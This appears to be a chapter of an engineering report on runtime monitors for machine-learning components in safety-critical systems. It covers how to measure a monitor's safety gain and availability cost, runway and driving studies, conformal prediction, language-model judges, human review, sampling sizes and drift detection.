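An out-of-distribution monitor can be worth having even if it is poor at finding errors, because it rejects inputs unlike those the AI was tested on. Tests support a claim about the AI only in conditions like those of the tests. If an AI that was never tested in heavy fog happens to be right in it, the owner still has no test evidence that it will be right the next time.

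### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. In their general form, these compare the expected safety and performance of the whole system with and without the monitor. For n separate test cases in which the AI is simply right or wrong, they become:

- Safety gain (SG) = cases in which the AI is wrong and the monitor rejects the result / n
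- Residual hazard (RH) = cases in which the AI is wrong and the monitor accepts the result / n
- Availability cost (AC) = cases in which the AI is right and the monitor rejects the result / n

The sum SG + RH is the AI's error rate without a monitor. The monitor accepts a share 1 − SG − AC of all cases, so

error rate among accepted results = RH / (1 − SG − AC).

This last figure matters because any monitor can lower the residual hazard by rejecting more cases. If a monitor rejects 40% of cases at random, the residual hazard falls by 40%, but the results it accepts are no more reliable than before.

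In an image-classification test by Guerin and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 32.5% of the images. One monitor, meant to illustrate the measures rather than to perform well, rejected 22.8% of all images and had a safety gain of 0.074. Rejecting as many images at random would be expected to achieve the same gain (0.228 × 0.325 = 0.074). A monitor's safety gain can therefore look respectable even when it is no better than that of random rejection.

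### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues applied all three kinds of monitor to an AI that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway. An image counts as an error if the AI misses the runway, outlines it too inaccurately or reports a false one.

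The operating-domain monitor checks that the aircraft is inside a cone of normal approach positions and attitudes. The out-of-distribution monitor sets quantile limits on the four image properties that Torens and colleagues used. The model-scope monitor applies box abstraction to a layer just before the network's output. The table's last column is calculated from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
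|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating-domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Operating-domain and model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls by almost half. The AI is wrong on about 447 images, of which the monitors catch 215 and miss 232. They also reject 688 images on which the AI is right. The AI is wrong on 232, or 17.7%, of the 1,309 images they accept. Rejecting the same 40.8% of images at random would have left a residual hazard of about 0.120, so most of the apparent improvement comes from using the AI less.

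The AI is wrong on 38% of the images the model-scope monitor rejects, compared with 22% for the operating-domain monitor and 21% for the out-of-distribution monitor. The last two figures are barely above the AI's overall error rate. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two rejects many more images without making the AI more reliable on the accepted images.

This comparison is a little unfair to the operating-domain monitor because some test images lie outside the approach cone, where the AI is not meant to be used. Rejecting those images is correct even if the AI's output is right. A real aircraft on a normal approach would seldom trigger this monitor.

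Even so, the results are far from what a safety argument needs. The separator's monitor and fallback had to catch 9 out of 10 losses of control to keep the demand on the trip unchanged. The three runway monitors catch fewer than half of the AI's errors on single images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then degraded the 2,212 images in five ways (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and noise), each at three strengths. Position and attitude stayed the same, so only the other two monitors could react.

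Under the strongest noise, the AI is wrong on 81.6% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor has a residual hazard of 0.000 and an availability cost of 0.184, which means it rejects every image, including the 18.4% the AI gets right. That is sensible when the camera image is so poor, but the monitor also rejects 99.8% of the images under the weakest noise, where the AI is still right on 68%. In these conditions, the monitor does not separate the AI's correct results from its wrong ones.

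The model-scope monitor does worse than chance under noise. At the strongest noise level, the AI is wrong on 88.6% of the images this monitor accepts, compared with 81.6% of all images. This is probably because the monitor examines the network's values for each runway the AI reports. If the AI misses a runway and reports none, the monitor has nothing to examine and treats the image as normal. Anyone who uses such a monitor for a crane or a car should separately test whether it detects missed objects, since these are often the most dangerous errors.

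### Results from roads and factories

Results from other fields are no more encouraging. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use the weather, scene, time of day and image quality to predict when a car's object detector will miss something. They compared their monitor with three common classifiers and a monitor that rejects at random. They report that two of the classifiers were no better than the random monitor at improving safety.

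Salvi and colleagues' own monitor caught none of the errors involving missed cars directly ahead, the hazard that matters most in their study. Its safety gain was zero and its availability cost was 0.032. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of these errors but unnecessarily rejected 77% of all images. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor protects against this hazard, but these figures do not support that conclusion. The results also need caution because the sum of safety gain and residual hazard (SG + RH) should be the same for every monitor on one test set, but it ranges from 0.40 to 0.47 for missed objects in general.

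Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, report better results from a Renault factory where an AI inspects welds. In an independent test of 11,000 images, simple rules on brightness and blur detected 90% to 100% of the degraded images, and 68% to 79% of the alarms were correct. The test did not measure whether the monitor caught the AI's wrong verdicts on welds.

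The share of correct alarms would also fall in a factory with few degraded images. If half the test images were degraded, a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.79 imply that the monitor rejects about 26% of good images. If only 1 image in 100 is degraded in production, about 4% of the alarms will be correct.

The AI's results improved most clearly in the drone flights, but mainly because many of the images came from far outside its operating domain. For inputs that look normal, none of these studies demonstrates a monitor that catches most errors and still leaves the AI available most of the time.

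### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Most monitors produce a score, such as the distance d, and reject a result when the score passes a threshold. Torens and colleagues describe choosing the threshold as a trade-off between the AI's performance and its availability. Assigning costs can make this trade-off explicit.

Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong at a given score, M the cost of a missed error and F the cost of a false rejection. If a correct rejection costs nothing, accepting the result has an expected cost of pM, and rejecting it (1 − p)F. Rejection is cheaper when

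p > F / (F + M).

To find p for each score, engineers need test cases that the monitor has not been fitted to and that include enough errors.

Suppose an unnecessary switch to the fallback on the separator costs €500, an unwanted shutdown €50,000 and a wrecked compressor €5 million. If the trip works 99 times out of 100, an error the monitor misses costs on average 0.99 × 50,000 + 0.01 × 5,000,000, or roughly €100,000. The monitor should then reject the AI's command when the chance of an error exceeds about 0.5%. Without the trip, a missed error costs €5 million and the threshold falls to 0.01%. That threshold would be hard to justify, because showing that the chance of an error is so low would take about 30,000 error-free test cases at similar scores.

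The runway results allow a similar calculation. If a missed error costs R times as much as a false rejection, the cost per image is R × RH + AC. The cheapest choice depends on R:

- Below about 1.7, use no monitor.
- From 1.7 to 3.9, use the model-scope monitor.
- From 3.9 to 4.7, add the operating-domain monitor.
- Above 4.7, reject every image and do without the AI.

Using all three monitors together never gives the lowest cost. A wrong runway position that reaches the autopilot probably costs much more than five false rejections, so a system that acts on single images would work better without this AI. Where people can be injured, the safety requirement should first set a maximum residual hazard. Designers can then compare costs to choose among the thresholds that meet it.

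### Waiting for repeated rejections

A monitor that performs well on single images can perform poorly over a whole journey. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for pedestrian detection in 53 simulated drives, each up to 220 images long. On individual images, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Without the monitor, 15% of the drives had accidents, and the monitor prevented only half of these. It also cut the time the car was moving by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive.

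The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends judging a monitor within the system it protects. One way is to run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes.

A persistence filter reduces unnecessary interventions by acting only after several rejections in a row. Kaakai and Raffi justify this by noting that in a system without single points of failure, one wrong result cannot cause a disaster by itself, but a continuing error is more dangerous.

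Suppose a monitor falsely rejects 6.5% of images, each independently of the others. The first false alarm then comes after about 15 images on average. If the filter triggers a stop only after three rejections in a row, the chance that any three consecutive images are all falsely rejected is 0.065³, or about 0.03%. Over a drive of 220 images, the chance of a false stop is about 6%, whereas without the filter almost every drive would have one.

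Waiting for three rejections in a row delays the alarm. If the monitor rejects 80% of the images once the AI starts to fail, it takes an average of 1.25 images to get one rejection and 4.8 to get three in a row. At ten images per second and 40 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 4 metres further before the alarm. Requiring three rejections out of the last five images shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

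Real errors are rarely independent. A patch of fog can cause dozens of false rejections in a row, and the filter will not remove them. Engineers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on recorded sequences instead of calculating it from single images.

The longest permissible wait depends on the equipment. In the scenario studied by Salvi and colleagues, the car's tracking software loses a stopped car after nine missed images in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images per second, this takes 1.4 seconds. A filter that needs ten rejections uses one second of that, leaving at most 0.4 seconds for everything else.

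Kaakai and Raffi propose combining monitors that work on three timescales. A present-time monitor checks the current value, a near-past monitor looks for patterns such as oscillation in recent values, and a near-future monitor extends the trend. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* similarly uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its operating domain. Kaakai and Raffi's factory results cover only present-time monitoring, so they do not show how well the combination works.

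On the separator, a near-past monitor could react when the AI repeatedly opens and closes the outlet valve, and a near-future monitor could project the level's trend forward. In the fast failure, the level rises by 8.3 points a minute, so it goes from 60% to the 70% bound in 72 seconds, and an early warning would be valuable. But if each reading can be wrong by 1 point, two readings 10 seconds apart can give a false trend of 12 points a minute, which is steeper than the fast failure. Measuring the trend over a full minute reduces this error to 2 points a minute but takes most of the 72 seconds.

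## Checking individual AI results before they are used

In the earlier example, foam made the separator's level sensor read 55% when the liquid was at 75%, and none of the monitors on the AI's inputs or internal values detected the error. Checking the AI's result against something it did not use, such as the laws of physics or a second measurement, can sometimes reveal such an error. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the fewest resources, so that the more demanding ones are used only on what is left. The table lists five checks in order of the resources they need.

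| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | A missing value, an old time stamp, a valve command of 130% | Any wrong value within the range |
| Physical plausibility | A level that rises faster than the inflow allows | Wrong values that obey the physics |
| Second method | Errors that only one of the two methods makes | Errors that both make |
| Stated uncertainty | Results that the AI marks as doubtful | Confident errors |
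| Human review | Errors of meaning and context that no rule describes | Errors the reviewer overlooks, and anything too fast to read |

### Rate of change and mass balance

Suppose the separator's AI reports, with every valve command, the level it expects one minute later. The range check is a line of ordinary code that rejects values below 0% or above 100%. The plausibility checks need two more facts. Let the vessel hold 10 cubic metres between 0% and 100%, and let the highest inflow be 50 cubic metres an hour. Then

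change in level = 100 × (inflow − outflow) × time / volume.

In the fast failure, the outlet is shut and the highest inflow raises the level by 100 × (50/60) / 10 = 8.3 points a minute. Any AI prediction of a faster rise is wrong.

The mass balance is stricter because it uses the actual flows. If the AI shuts the outlet at full inflow and predicts that the level will stay at 50%, the balance gives 58%, and the check rejects the result. But if the AI correctly predicts 58% and still shuts the outlet, the figures agree and the check accepts a bad command. A plausibility check like this therefore doesn't replace the rule against closing the outlet during high inflow.

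The balance can also reveal the foam. If the true level rises from 55% to 75% in ten minutes while the reading stays at 55%, 2 cubic metres of liquid are unaccounted for. But if each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the balance can be off by up to about 3 percentage points after ten minutes and 20 after an hour, so foam that builds up over an hour would look like meter error.

Image recognition results can be checked against fewer physical laws. Dario and colleagues mention a monitor that checks for detected objects that are abnormal in size or position, or that change their label or disappear between images. Like the model-scope monitor in the runway tests, this monitor cannot react to an object the AI never reported.

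### A second method and shared errors

A second method can be another type of level sensor, a simple physical model or another AI. When two methods disagree by more than their normal errors, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. On the separator, it would be sensible to act on the higher of the two levels until someone finds the cause.

The comparison is much less useful if both methods tend to fail on the same cases. This is hard to avoid in computer vision because, as Dario and colleagues point out, there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network. The second method is usually another network, often trained on similar images.

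Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among language models. They used the models as judges, which means that each model had to pick the better of two answers, and compared the choices with reference labels. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five small models, each prompted in two different ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5.

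Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, averaged 92% accuracy on one set of questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single judge. On a second set, the judges averaged 71% and the majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

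Mixing different kinds of judge helped somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models, with one prompt each, to six strong ones, n_eff rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5%. These are judgements about text, so the numbers do not apply to level sensors or cameras. But they suggest that buying the second AI from another supplier is weak evidence that the two AIs are independent. A mass balance is a better check on a neural network because it works differently.

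### Calibration and abstaining

An AI can also output a confidence level with each result and abstain when confidence is too low, leaving the decision to the fallback controller or a person. This is useful only if the confidence levels are roughly correct. When an AI is calibrated, 95% of its results with 95% confidence are correct. To check calibration, engineers group test results by confidence level and count the correct ones in each group. If 880 out of 1,000 results at 95% confidence are correct, the AI is overconfident, and its error rate for those results is 12% instead of 5%.

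A confidence score can be well calibrated without being useful. An AI that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every result is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its score to decide which results to reject.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an AI's past errors into an error range for its next result. It works with any model and needs no retraining. For the separator's level forecast, the steps are:

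1. Collect n calibration cases that the AI was not trained on and for which the true level is known.
2. Calculate the size of the error in each case.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the share α of ranges that may miss the true value, and take the error at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the range.

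Suppose nine cases gave errors of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 3.0 and 5.1 points. For α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 3.0. A forecast of 66% becomes a range of 63% to 69%, which is below the monitor's bound of 70%. For α = 0.1, k is 9, the ninth error is 5.1, and the range widens to 60.9% to 71.1%. An AI instructed to abstain whenever the range reaches the bound would now hand over.

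The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the n old errors. The chance that it is no larger than the old error at position k is therefore at least k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. For α = 0.05, the nine cases give k = 10, but there are only nine old errors, so the method cannot give a finite range. A finite range requires at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

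This guarantee holds on average over all cases, so it can be met even if the ranges are usually wrong in one type of flow. Suppose 5% of the separator's operation is slug flow, in which liquid arrives in large plugs. If the ranges contain the true level 94% of the time in steady flow and only 14% of the time in slug flow, the average is still 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 90%. Engineers can calibrate the ranges separately for slug flow if they have enough slug-flow cases.

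The guarantee also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. A worn sensor or a new well with heavier oil can break this condition. The formula will still produce a range, but nobody knows how often it contains the true level. Readings taken seconds apart are a more common problem, because a thousand of them may contain little more information than a few dozen well-spaced ones.

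### An application to railway signals

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied conformal prediction to AI that locates railway signals in images taken from the front of a train. They collected 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines. For each signal the AI found, they measured how far the true outline extended beyond the AI's box. They used these measurements in the conformal formula to calculate a margin to add on all sides of the AI's boxes.

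With α = 0.1, the enlarged boxes of three existing detection networks contained 92% to 99% of the signals in the test images, so the guarantee held. But the guarantee covers only signals that the AI found. One network, after further training on railway images, needed the smallest margins, partly because it reported few signals and placed those accurately. A driver who relies on the AI is in more danger from a missed signal than from a badly drawn box.

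Andéol and colleagues also tried a guarantee for whole images, which takes missed signals into account. For two of the three networks, no margin was large enough, because there is no box to enlarge when the AI reports nothing. After further training, the network with the small margins could meet the strictest version of the guarantee only with boxes enlarged by a factor of about 26, which are useless in practice. Conformal prediction can accurately reflect a detector's quality, but it cannot improve a poor detector. Calibration and test images could also come from the same line, so the results don't show how well the margins would work on a new one.

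### Language models: rules and sources

The checker first has to split a language model's text into separate claims, because the text has no single range or balance to check. It can then give each claim to the least resource-intensive check that can decide it.

A program can check many claims in technical documents with only a rule or a calculation. It can look up whether a valve number exists and whether a procedure is the current version, and it can recalculate a sum. If a draft procedure for the separator has the operator close the inlet at 90%, the program can reject it because the trip already acts at 85%.

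Rules also help with quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, has a program check whether each quoted passage appears word for word in the source. A second model then judges whether the passage supports the claim. The first step finds invented quotations, and the second is needed to find genuine ones that do not support the claim.

Language models can perform badly at checks that a simple lookup could do. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 language models with online search judged whether 100 references were valid. Half were, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy, but the models averaged 38%.

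Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists, and a working link to a relevant document is weak evidence that the claim is right. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web links. For the models from the leading companies, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 reduced the supported share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model did the scoring, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements, so these figures also contain errors. Newer models may do better, and a plant's own document collection is easier to search than the web.

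### Language models: a second model as judge

A model judge is much cheaper than a person, and it can agree with people at a high rate. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether an AI had completed administrative tasks in health care. It agreed with human reviewers in 112 of 120 comparisons (93.3%), as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.

However, overall agreement is a poor measure for safety. If 2% of results are wrong, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. The owner needs to know what share of the wrong results the judge accepts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives the figures to calculate this for a judge that graded answers to legal questions. The judge agreed with people in 88.3% of cases, accepted 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones. That is a good result, but the judge had an official answer to compare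 against, which a plant usually lacks.

Automatic checkers that work without known correct answers vary widely in how strict they are. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared five of them with human labels for whether a passage supports a scientific claim. If 100 out of 1,000 claims were unsupported, the most lenient checker would, at the measured error rates, accept 46 of them and wrongly reject 90 of the 900 supported claims. GPT-4o, an older model, would accept only 8 unsupported claims but wrongly reject 486 supported ones. When the checkers examined the same AI-written answers, the share of claims they marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. A supplier's figure for unsupported claims therefore means little without the name of the checker and its error rates.

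Goo and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose a threshold. They take n claims that people have labelled as unsupported and sort them by the checker's support score, from lowest to highest. They then flag every new claim that scores no higher than the claim at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 99 such claims and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score, and the rule catches at least 90% of unsupported claims on average. The guarantee again depends on conditions staying the same. If the plant's unsupported claims are harder to recognise than those in the calibration set, the checker will miss more, so Goo and colleagues advise owners to recalibrate on their own material.

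Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may help a reviewer find an error. But it is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, and it can change when developers retrain the model, so a safety argument should not depend on it.

### What nuclear plants delegate

Nuclear power stations produce a lot of paperwork, and many now use language models for it. Nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI this year, and most did, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

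Much of this work is searching for information. After a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon (2026) and three industry bodies made an assistant called NIVA available to plants across North America. It answers questions from industry documents, finds reports of similar past events, and cites the source records so that staff can check the answers. Citations make checking quicker, but Onweller and colleagues' results suggest that staff still have to open the records.

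AI also sorts the condition reports in which nuclear plants record every problem. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes experienced staff spending tens of hours on these reports, which cover anything from broken office chairs to leaks. Software from Nuclearn now classifies them and sends them to the right people. SJF Ventures, an investor in Nuclearn, claims in *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* that in one case the software automated 87% of over 38,000 reports with 99.95% accuracy. If that accuracy applies to the roughly 33,000 automated reports, about 17 were handled incorrectly. The seriousness of those errors would depend heavily on whether the reports concerned problems like broken chairs or leaks.

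In nuclear licensing, AI writes drafts and experts review them. Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient* describes a test in which an AI tool converted a safety document into the format for a licence application in one day instead of four to six weeks. The tool marked gaps where it lacked data, a form of abstaining, and a specialist then checked the document for accuracy and technical depth. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI gets "between 70 and 90% of the way there" and that the expert remains responsible.

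People also still make the operating decisions. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects this to last for a very long time, IT之家 reports. But AI use is moving closer to operations. Nuclearn (2026) says several plants already use its new product, which combines live sensor data with maintenance records to diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms. In the announcement, Nuclearn promises faster diagnosis but gives no rate of wrong diagnoses. An engineer with an active alarm may have only minutes to check the AI's explanation, whereas a specialist can spend days on a licensing document.

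### What human review leaves behind

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 maintenance instructions and makes an error in 2% of them. If the reviewer misses 20% of errors, and is equally likely to miss any of them, the share of instructions that are still wrong is

0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

Suppose 20 of an AI's 1,000 instructions are wrong. A reviewer who misses 20% of the errors leaves 4 wrong instructions, or 0.4% of the total, while one who misses 60% leaves 12, or 1.2%. Reviewers tend to check less as they come to trust the AI, so a person who misses 20% of errors at first could miss 60% a year later.

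A reviewer's miss rate should be measured on errors like those the AI makes. A rate measured on planted spelling mistakes and wrong units may not apply to a well-written instruction that names the wrong valve. Asking reviewers how carefully they check is also unreliable. In the *GhostCite* survey of researchers, as summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 87% said that they always verify citations from AI, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

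Adding an automatic check before the reviewer may reduce errors less than expected. Suppose half of the 20 errors are crude and half are subtle, and the reviewer finds all the crude ones but misses 40% of the subtle ones, leaving 4 errors. If a program first removes all the crude errors but none of the subtle ones, 4 errors still remain, because the program catches only errors that the reviewer would have found anyway. Multiplying the two miss rates, 50% and 20%, would give the wrong answer of 2 remaining errors. The program still saves the reviewer time, and safety improves if the reviewer spends that time on the subtle errors.

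### How many results to check

An owner who wants to let some results through without review can first check a random sample. The 3/p rule used earlier for test demands gives its approximate size. For the exact size, the chance of n independent results without an error, (1 − p)ⁿ, must again be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

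n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Rounded up, the numbers are:

- 299 results without an error for a rate below 1%
- 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%
- 5,990 for a rate below 0.05%, which is the accuracy claimed for the condition reports

If the sample contains one error, the claim fails, even if the owner corrects the error. A plan that allows one error needs 473 results to support an error rate below 1%. The owner has to choose between these plans before looking at the sample.

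The formula also holds only if whoever checks the sample finds every error. If the checker misses 20% of them, finding no errors in 299 results supports only an error rate below 1.25%, because 0.8 × 1.25% = 1%. If the checker misses 60%, the limit is 2.5%. Having two people check the sample separately is therefore worthwhile, even if one person is enough for daily work. The owner also has to repeat the sampling as the plant and the AI change.

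The rare cases in a plant are often the critical ones, and a random sample contains few of them. If 1% of the AI's results concern emergencies, a sample of 299 contains about three of them, and there is a 5% chance that it contains none. Suppose the AI is wrong in 30% of emergencies and never otherwise. Its overall error rate is only 0.3%, and there is a roughly 40% chance that the sample contains no errors. In that case, the owner would correctly conclude that the overall error rate is below 1%, but would know almost nothing about the error rate in emergencies.

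Emergencies therefore need their own sample, with 299 error-free cases to support a claim that the AI's error rate in them is below 1%. Past incidents will rarely provide that many, so most cases have to come from a simulator. Small variations of one scenario do not count as independent cases. With 30 error-free cases, the owner can claim only that the error rate is below about 10%. With only that assurance, the AI should abstain in an emergency unless a person has time to check its result.

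## Tracking the AI's performance over months of operation

An error-free sample shows only how the AI performed under the plant's conditions at the time. Six months later, the oil may be heavier or the supplier may have replaced the model, and the error rate may have doubled without any single result looking odd. To detect such a change, the owner needs a record of what the AI did and a steady supply of checked results.

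### What to log

Whatever the law requires, a log is good enough if an engineer who was not there can use it to reconstruct a single result. The record of one control cycle for the separator could contain the following invented entries.

| Field | Example | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Level 62%, pressure 41 bar, inflow 38 m³/h, each with its own time stamp | A stuck or outdated reading |
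| Model version | Model 4.2, input scaling 7, settings of 3 March | A change in the software |
| Result | Open outlet valve to 55%, expected level in one minute 61% | A command that does not fit the inputs |
| Monitor verdict | Accepted, with the score of each check | A check that is close to its limit |
| Operator action | None, or "took over valve at 14:02:10" | An outcome that the operator caused, not the AI |
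| Outcome | Level one minute later 64%, auditor's verdict added on 9 April | The AI's error |

The inputs have to be the values the AI received, including any gaps. Databases often fill in or correct values later, which makes the AI's mistakes look inexplicable. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four hospital AIs and used the patient data as they stood at the time of each prediction.

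Storage is no problem for the separator, because one 200-byte record per second comes to about 6 gigabytes a year. A crane camera that takes ten 200-kilobyte images a second produces about 170 gigabytes a day, so its owner will probably keep only some of them. The log needs a random sample of images from ordinary operation as well as those around alarms and interventions, because the latter alone would leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

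### Four reasons for a rising error rate

Drift is a change over time that can degrade an AI's performance. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. In a plant it is worth separating two more causes, because they need different repairs:

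- The inputs change. A new well raises the inflow, and the AI works more often in conditions that were rare in its training data. A second flow meter confirms the higher readings.
- The relation changes. Heavier oil drains more slowly, so the right valve command at a level of 60% is no longer what it was. The readings may look the same as last year, and only checked results reveal the problem.
- A sensor decays. Its readings shift while those of an independent sensor do not.
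- The supplier changes something. Engineers can detect this by regularly running the AI on the same few hundred recorded inputs. If the results differ by more than the AI's usual variation, the software has changed.

Sensor decay can also affect the monitor. Suppose the separator's monitor has its own level sensor, which reads half a point lower every month. After a year, the monitor reacts at a true level of 76% instead of 70%. In the fast failure, the level rises another 11 points before the fallback stops it, so it reaches 87% and passes the trip limit of 85%.

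Many tools look for data drift by comparing recent inputs with a reference period. A common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of inflow readings used to be below 30 m³/h and 50% are now, the statistic is at least 0.2. With enough readings, the usual significance test detects even very small differences. For two sets of 100,000 independent readings, a gap of about 0.006 is significant at the 5% level, although it may have no effect on the AI's performance.

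Operators have to track data drift and performance separately. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detectors on chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19, and found that an AI's performance is a poor indicator of whether its inputs have changed. A change in the inputs may also leave the AI's results as good as before.

### When the right answer comes late or never

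Some predictions can be checked automatically soon after they are made. The separator's AI predicts the level one minute ahead, so each prediction can be compared with the sensor reading a minute later. Checking takes longer in hospitals. In Kopanitsa's study, an AI's warnings of transfers to intensive care could be checked after one to three days, and a sepsis AI's predictions after 3 to 14 days. A diagnostic AI's results could be checked only after two to eight weeks, so its latest complete error rate could be two months old.

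Some of the AI's predictions can never be checked, because somebody acted on them. If the AI warns that the vessel will overfill and the operator closes the inlet, the vessel doesn't overfill, and a simple count would record the warning as a false alarm. The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues mentions the same difficulty in medicine, where a prediction changes the treatment and therefore the outcome.

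Auditing a random sample of an AI's decisions can reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers AIs that issue reports without a radiologist. Hospitals normally find errors by comparing radiologists' readings, but no radiologist reads these X-rays. The paper therefore suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images that the AI called normal. It warns against relying on incident reports, because people report few of the incidents that involve medical devices.

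Proxy measures are faster and cheaper than audits. They include the share of missing inputs, the number of monitor rejections, and how often the AI and the fallback controller would give different commands. They can show that something has changed, but the only way to tell whether the change made the AI worse is to check its results.

The override rate, the share of results that operators reject or change, is a tempting proxy because it costs nothing to collect. Leaving aside unnecessary overrides,

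override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that operators catch.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and operators catch 80% of the errors, so they override it in 3.2% of cases. A year later the override rate is 1.6%. The AI's error rate may have fallen to 2%, or it may still be 4% while operators now catch only 40% of the errors. In the first case 0.4% of results are wrong and uncorrected, compared with 2.4% in the second. Auditors who don't know what the operator decided can tell these cases apart.

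The hospital data give little reason to trust staff responses as a proxy for the AI's accuracy. Two of Kopanitsa's systems had records of how staff acknowledged or overrode the AI, and neither showed a clear association between those responses and the AI's declining accuracy.

### A control chart for monthly audits

If auditors check 200 random results a month and the AI's normal error rate is 2%, they should find four errors in an average month. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.98. A control chart plots the monthly count against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. Here the limit is 4 + 3 × 1.98 = 9.9, so ten or more errors trigger action. If the AI has not changed, this happens in about 0.75% of months, or once in 11 years.

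If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the auditors find eight errors in an average month, which is still below the limit. The chance of finding ten or more in a month is about 28%, so the chart takes 1 / 0.28 = 3.6 months on average to signal. It has a 14% chance of not signalling within six months. If the AI produces 10,000 results a month, the doubling adds 200 wrong results every month, or about 700 on average before the chart signals, and more if late answers delay the signal.

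The monthly chart is slow to detect a change because it uses only the current month's errors. Three months with eight or nine errors each are together strong evidence of a change, but none reaches the threshold of ten.

### Cumulative sums and larger samples

A cumulative-sum chart adds up the excess from month to month. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the formula for an upward change:

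Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k),

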